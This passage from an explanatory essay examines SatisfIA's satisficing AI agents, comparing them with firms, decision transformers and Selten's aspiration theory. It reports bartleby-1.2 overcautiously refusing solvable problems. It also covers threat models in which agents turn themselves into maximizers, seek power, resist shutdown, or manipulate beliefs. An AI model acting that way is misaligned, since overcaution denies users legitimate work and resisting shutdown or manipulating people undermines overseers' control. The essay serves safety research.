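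Decision transformers are closer to SatisfIA because they also receive a target. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a neural network to predict actions from a desired total reward and the preceding states and actions. As *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) describes, each reward the agent receives is subtracted from the target. Nothing guarantees that the agent will meet the target. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested several versions and found large gaps between the target and the actual reward. In one simulated running task, changing the target made almost no difference. Their own version follows targets more closely, but they prove that under certain assumptions it becomes a maximizer when the target is extremely high.

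In active inference, the goal is a probability distribution over states or observations. The agent favors plans with low expected free energy. This quantity is lower when the predicted states match the preferred ones and when the agent expects to learn more about its environment (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025, *Prior preferences in active inference agents*). A SatisfIA task usually specifies only a few expected values and leaves the rest of the distribution open.

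Heitzig has since returned to objective functions in a milder form. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an agent that "softly" maximizes people's power to achieve a wide range of possible goals. "Softly" means that the agent favors actions with better expected results but still chooses partly at random.

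## How far the comparison holds, and whether such agents are safer

Dima and colleagues cite a 1956 article by Simon but nothing by Cyert or March. SatisfIA's agents are therefore analogous to Cyert and March's firms rather than derived from them, although Simon influenced both. They are most alike in that neither maximizes a single objective function, but their procedures differ a good deal.

### The two procedures side by side

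Managers look for alternatives mainly when results fall short, whereas a SatisfIA agent makes a new choice at every step until the task ends, whether things are going well or badly.

Managers look for solutions close to what the firm already does, so they may never consider anything drastic. The agent's calculations cover every action in its world model, including the drastic ones. A firm's moderation probably comes partly from this narrow search, and an agent that plans over a complete model lacks that protection.

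One of the safety criteria that Dima and colleagues suggest would restore part of it. It compares the agent with a default policy, which the agent could learn by watching people do similar tasks. An action's penalty is the logarithm of the agent's probability of taking it divided by the default policy's probability, plus the penalties expected at later steps. The agent has not settled its own probabilities yet, so it uses a rough estimate, such as 1/3 for a task with one metric. An action that people take half the time then lowers the penalty by about 0.4, and one that they take 1% of the time raises it by about 3.5.

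The procedures differ most after bad luck. Suppose an agent should collect ten apples in two days. On the first day it gets either two or six, with equal probability, depending on the weather. On the second day it can collect any number from zero to eight. At the start, its expected total ranges from four to twelve, so the target of ten is three quarters of the way up. After the first day, the agent aims three quarters of the way up the second day's range, which is six apples whatever the weather was, so it ends up with a total of eight or twelve.

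After a bad first day, the agent could still reach ten by collecting all eight apples. A manager who had promised ten would probably try, even at some risk. The agent doesn't try to catch up, so a loss gives it no reason to take extreme measures. But someone who needs ten apples this week gets only eight. Dima and colleagues propose favoring actions whose results vary less. In the earlier shopping example, that would mean walking instead of waiting for an unreliable bus.

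A firm's aspiration level rises with success, whereas a SatisfIA agent's target comes from its user and doesn't rise for the next task after good results. But the user can still ask for more each time. Dima and colleagues also point out that a larger system can give agents aspirations as subtasks while maximizing something overall. A head office does much the same when it sets sales targets for its branches to maximize the group's profit.

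Finally, a firm that exceeds its aspiration level loses a reason to search but does not object to the result. SatisfIA's goals, however, can have an upper limit as well as a lower one. The project's call for volunteers, *SatisfIA*, gives the example of a butler who should make 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C, so making two liters would be a failure. The butler may take up to ten minutes and use up to a dollar's worth of resources, and must succeed with at least 95 percent probability.

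### A model that revises its aspirations

An AI system can also adjust its own aspirations, as a firm does. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) built one in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, based on the economist Reinhard Selten's aspiration adaptation theory. Selten and Heinz Sauermann published that theory in 1962 as a theory of the firm, so this system does draw on the study of firms, though not through Cyert and March.

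Selten thought that optimizing an unfamiliar problem in limited time leads to an infinite regress. The decision maker would first have to find the best way to use the time, then the best way to find that, and so on. His theory instead gives each goal its own aspiration level on a scale of steps, with no exchange rate between goals. The decision maker needs an urgency order, which ranks the goals for raising, and a retreat goal, which is the one to lower when necessary. The retreat goal doesn't have to be the least urgent one. There are three rules:

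1. If no option meets all the levels, lower the retreat goal by one step.
2. If an option meets them all, raise the most urgent goal that can go up a step with some option still meeting every level.
3. When no goal can go up, choose an option that meets the levels.

Suppose option A scores 4 on safety and 2 on speed, and option B scores 2 on safety and 4 on speed. The decision maker wants at least 4 on safety and 3 on speed, which neither option offers. If speed is the retreat goal, the minimum for speed drops to 2 and A qualifies. If safety is the retreat goal, the minimum for safety drops to 3 and then to 2, and B qualifies.

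People seem to write aspiration-based programs without being told to. Hegelich and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which Rosenfeld and Kraus examined 98 programs that computer science students wrote for search and pricing problems. None of the programs computed the exact optimum, and judges found the main features of Selten's theory in about three quarters of them. But unlike SatisfIA's approach, Selten's theory sets no upper limit on aspiration levels, which keep rising until no single goal can be raised any further.

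It has no lower limit either. If every option is terrible, the levels fall until one of them qualifies. Hegelich and colleagues therefore add a survival floor for each goal, below which the level can't fall. This gives four regimes:

- **Advance:** an option meets all the levels and there is room to raise one, so the model raises it.
- **Hold:** an option meets all the levels but none can go up, so the model keeps them and uses the urgency order to break ties.
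- **Retreat:** no option meets all the levels but at least one meets all the floors, so the model lowers its levels.
- **Refuse:** every option falls below at least one floor, so the model rejects them all.

Their system, bartleby-1.2, uses a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters to score each option on four goals, such as system integrity and efficiency. Another component applies the rules, using levels, floors and priorities that an operator sets. The scores don't depend on these settings, so changing the priorities can't alter the model's assessment of the facts.

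The team tested the system on computer security decisions. The baseline in the table used the same language model and training data, but received the operator's settings in its prompt.

| Test | bartleby-1.2 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Security test, all cases | 292 of 352 | 275 of 352 |
| – both answers right when priorities change | 47 of 48 pairs | 35 of 48 pairs |
| – both answers right when floors change | 24 of 48 pairs | 12 of 48 pairs |
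| – safe option chosen when there is one | 57 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Test set fixed before training, all cases | 163 of 200 | 171 of 200 |

On the test set fixed before training, bartleby-1.2 scored 81.5 percent and the baseline 85.5 percent. Hegelich and colleagues call these scores statistically indistinguishable. Bartleby-1.2 had scored only 51.5 percent until they fixed a bug that mixed up the order of the goals. The advantage it had shown with changed priorities did not carry over to this test, where it got 15 of 30 pairs right and the baseline got 20.

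Both systems refused in all 80 cases where every option was destructive. A version that never saw the operator's settings but could answer "none of these" also refused in all 80, so refusing such options doesn't require Selten's theory. The floors also made bartleby-1.2 overcautious, and it refused 23 of the 80 problems that had a safe solution.

The system's failures with changed floors came from the scoring. The language model rated some risky actions as nearly harmless, so the rules allowed them. A floor can't protect against a danger the model doesn't recognize. Revising aspirations added another source of error. When the system carried its own revised levels through three successive decisions, the error in those levels more than doubled.

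### Would a satisficer stay a satisficer?

The best-known objection to satisficing agents is in Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Armstrong imagines an agent that wants an expected nine paperclips, so it is satisfied once it is 90 percent sure it has made ten. If it can rewrite itself, it could become a maximizer with the same utility function, which would expect at least as many paperclips because it always takes the best action available. If the satisficer can reach nine, it can also reach nine by becoming a maximizer, provided the change takes few resources. Its goal gives it no reason not to do this, and it may be easier than working out a modest plan.

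An upper limit blocks the last step. If the target is exactly nine, a maximizer that makes 1,000 paperclips misses it. But SatisfIA's basic guarantee covers only the expected number. An agent could turn itself into that maximizer with probability 0.9 percent and otherwise make nothing, which also gives nine on average. Or it could build a helper that maximizes the probability of having exactly nine. The helper would make no extra paperclips, but it might use vast resources to count and guard the ones it had, since the target limits only the number of paperclips.

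SatisfIA's hand-written decision algorithm helps prevent an agent from modifying itself, but does less to prevent it from getting other agents to maximize. The team acknowledges this second risk but leaves a rule against it outside the project's scope. Heitzig's *My lab's small AI safety agenda* (2024) includes a rough version of such a rule. Under the first of its six "laws", an agent must never optimize its behavior by any metric, and under the third, it must prevent other agents from doing so. Enforcing the third law would require power over those agents, which could conflict with the agenda's requirement that no agent acquire too much power.

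In 2015 Armstrong described a more basic problem, that a satisficer's behavior is undefined, because a threshold determines which plans are acceptable but not which of them the agent will follow. SatisfIA selects the plan through random choice and safety criteria, so much of the case for its safety depends on them.

Another worry is that a modest goal can still lead to maximizing if the agent tries to make certain of achieving it. In the discussion of *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, a critic suggests that an agent told to make a billion paperclips might eliminate humanity to improve its odds. Heitzig answers that the task must specify a probability of success well below 100 percent. In the tea example, that probability was 95 percent. If an ordinary way of making tea works 98 percent of the time, the agent doesn't need unusual methods. If it works only 90 percent of the time, the same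 instruction pushes the agent toward them. Whoever sets the task therefore has to know roughly how often ordinary methods succeed.

### Do satisficers seek power?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that satisficers tend to seek power for much the same reason as maximizers. An action that leaves more outcomes open serves more of the goals an agent might have. Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which leaves three other outcomes open. Each way of assigning the same four scores to these outcomes represents a different goal. In three quarters of the assignments, the highest score goes to an outcome that requires the agent to keep running, so a maximizer keeps running. A satisficer that picks at random among the satisfactory outcomes also keeps running three quarters of the time, on average across the assignments.

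Heitzig replies that the argument seems to assume that the agent picks its policy uniformly at random, whereas SatisfIA would use explicit safety criteria. This reply is only partly convincing, because the counting argument also applies to a maximizer, which does not choose at random. The argument does require the agent to treat outcomes alike except for their scores. Safety criteria can break that symmetry if they penalize keeping options open regardless of the agent's goal.

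Disordering potential, which Dima and colleagues loosely connect with power-seeking, favors being switched off to some extent. In the example, being switched off scores 0 and continuing to run scores log 3. If both actions are acceptable and β is 1, the agent draws being switched off as its candidate action three times out of four. But the criterion only helps choose among ways of fulfilling the aspiration. If the agent can't do its task after being switched off, the aspiration itself favors continuing to run.

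The task itself may still be harmful. Critics of the project argue that a very capable agent with the wrong goal is dangerous even if the goal is limited. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips, for example, may still come into deadly conflict with everyone else. Heitzig agrees that avoiding maximization is not enough, but considers it necessary. He thinks an AI system should also reject tasks that clash with other people's foreseeable goals, and that a human jury might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems. SatisfIA's algorithm includes neither safeguard and checks only whether a target is feasible.

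### From targets to human power

In more recent work, Heitzig addresses power directly, but focuses on the power humans have. The agent that Heitzig and Potham propose estimates how well people could achieve each of the goals they might have. Users don't give it a target, and it doesn't try to find out what people want.

For each possible goal, the agent calculates the probability that the person will attain it, discounted for delay. It then applies an exponent greater than 1 to each value and adds up the results. Heitzig and Potham suggest squaring the values. The person's power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum, so someone certain to attain whichever of eight goals they choose has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. Squaring favors reliability, so four goals with a 50% chance each count only as much as one certain goal.

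The agent then combines different people's power in a way that favors equality, and more power for someone who already has a great deal adds almost nothing to the score. In one version of the formula, two people with 3 bits each score 2.0 together, while two people with 1 and 5 bits score about 0.9.

The new design departs from SatisfIA's central rule against maximizing, because it softly maximizes long-term human power, which is a function of the state of the world. A parameter controls how soft the maximizing is. If each action has one certain result, one extra bit of long-term power makes an action twice as likely when the parameter is 1, and 1,024 times as likely when it is 10. The design also sets no level of power that counts as enough, so it gives up the aspiration as well as the strict ban on objective functions.

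Heitzig and Potham argue that their objective would encourage an agent to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. However, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) concludes that such an agent would by definition not disempower people, but might manipulate their beliefs and sometimes refuse to be paused or destroyed. An agent that increases people's power has a reason to keep running, because it can't help them while it is switched off. The paper bases these conclusions on simplified situations and a learning experiment in a small grid world, and calls for tests in large, safety-critical environments with real people.
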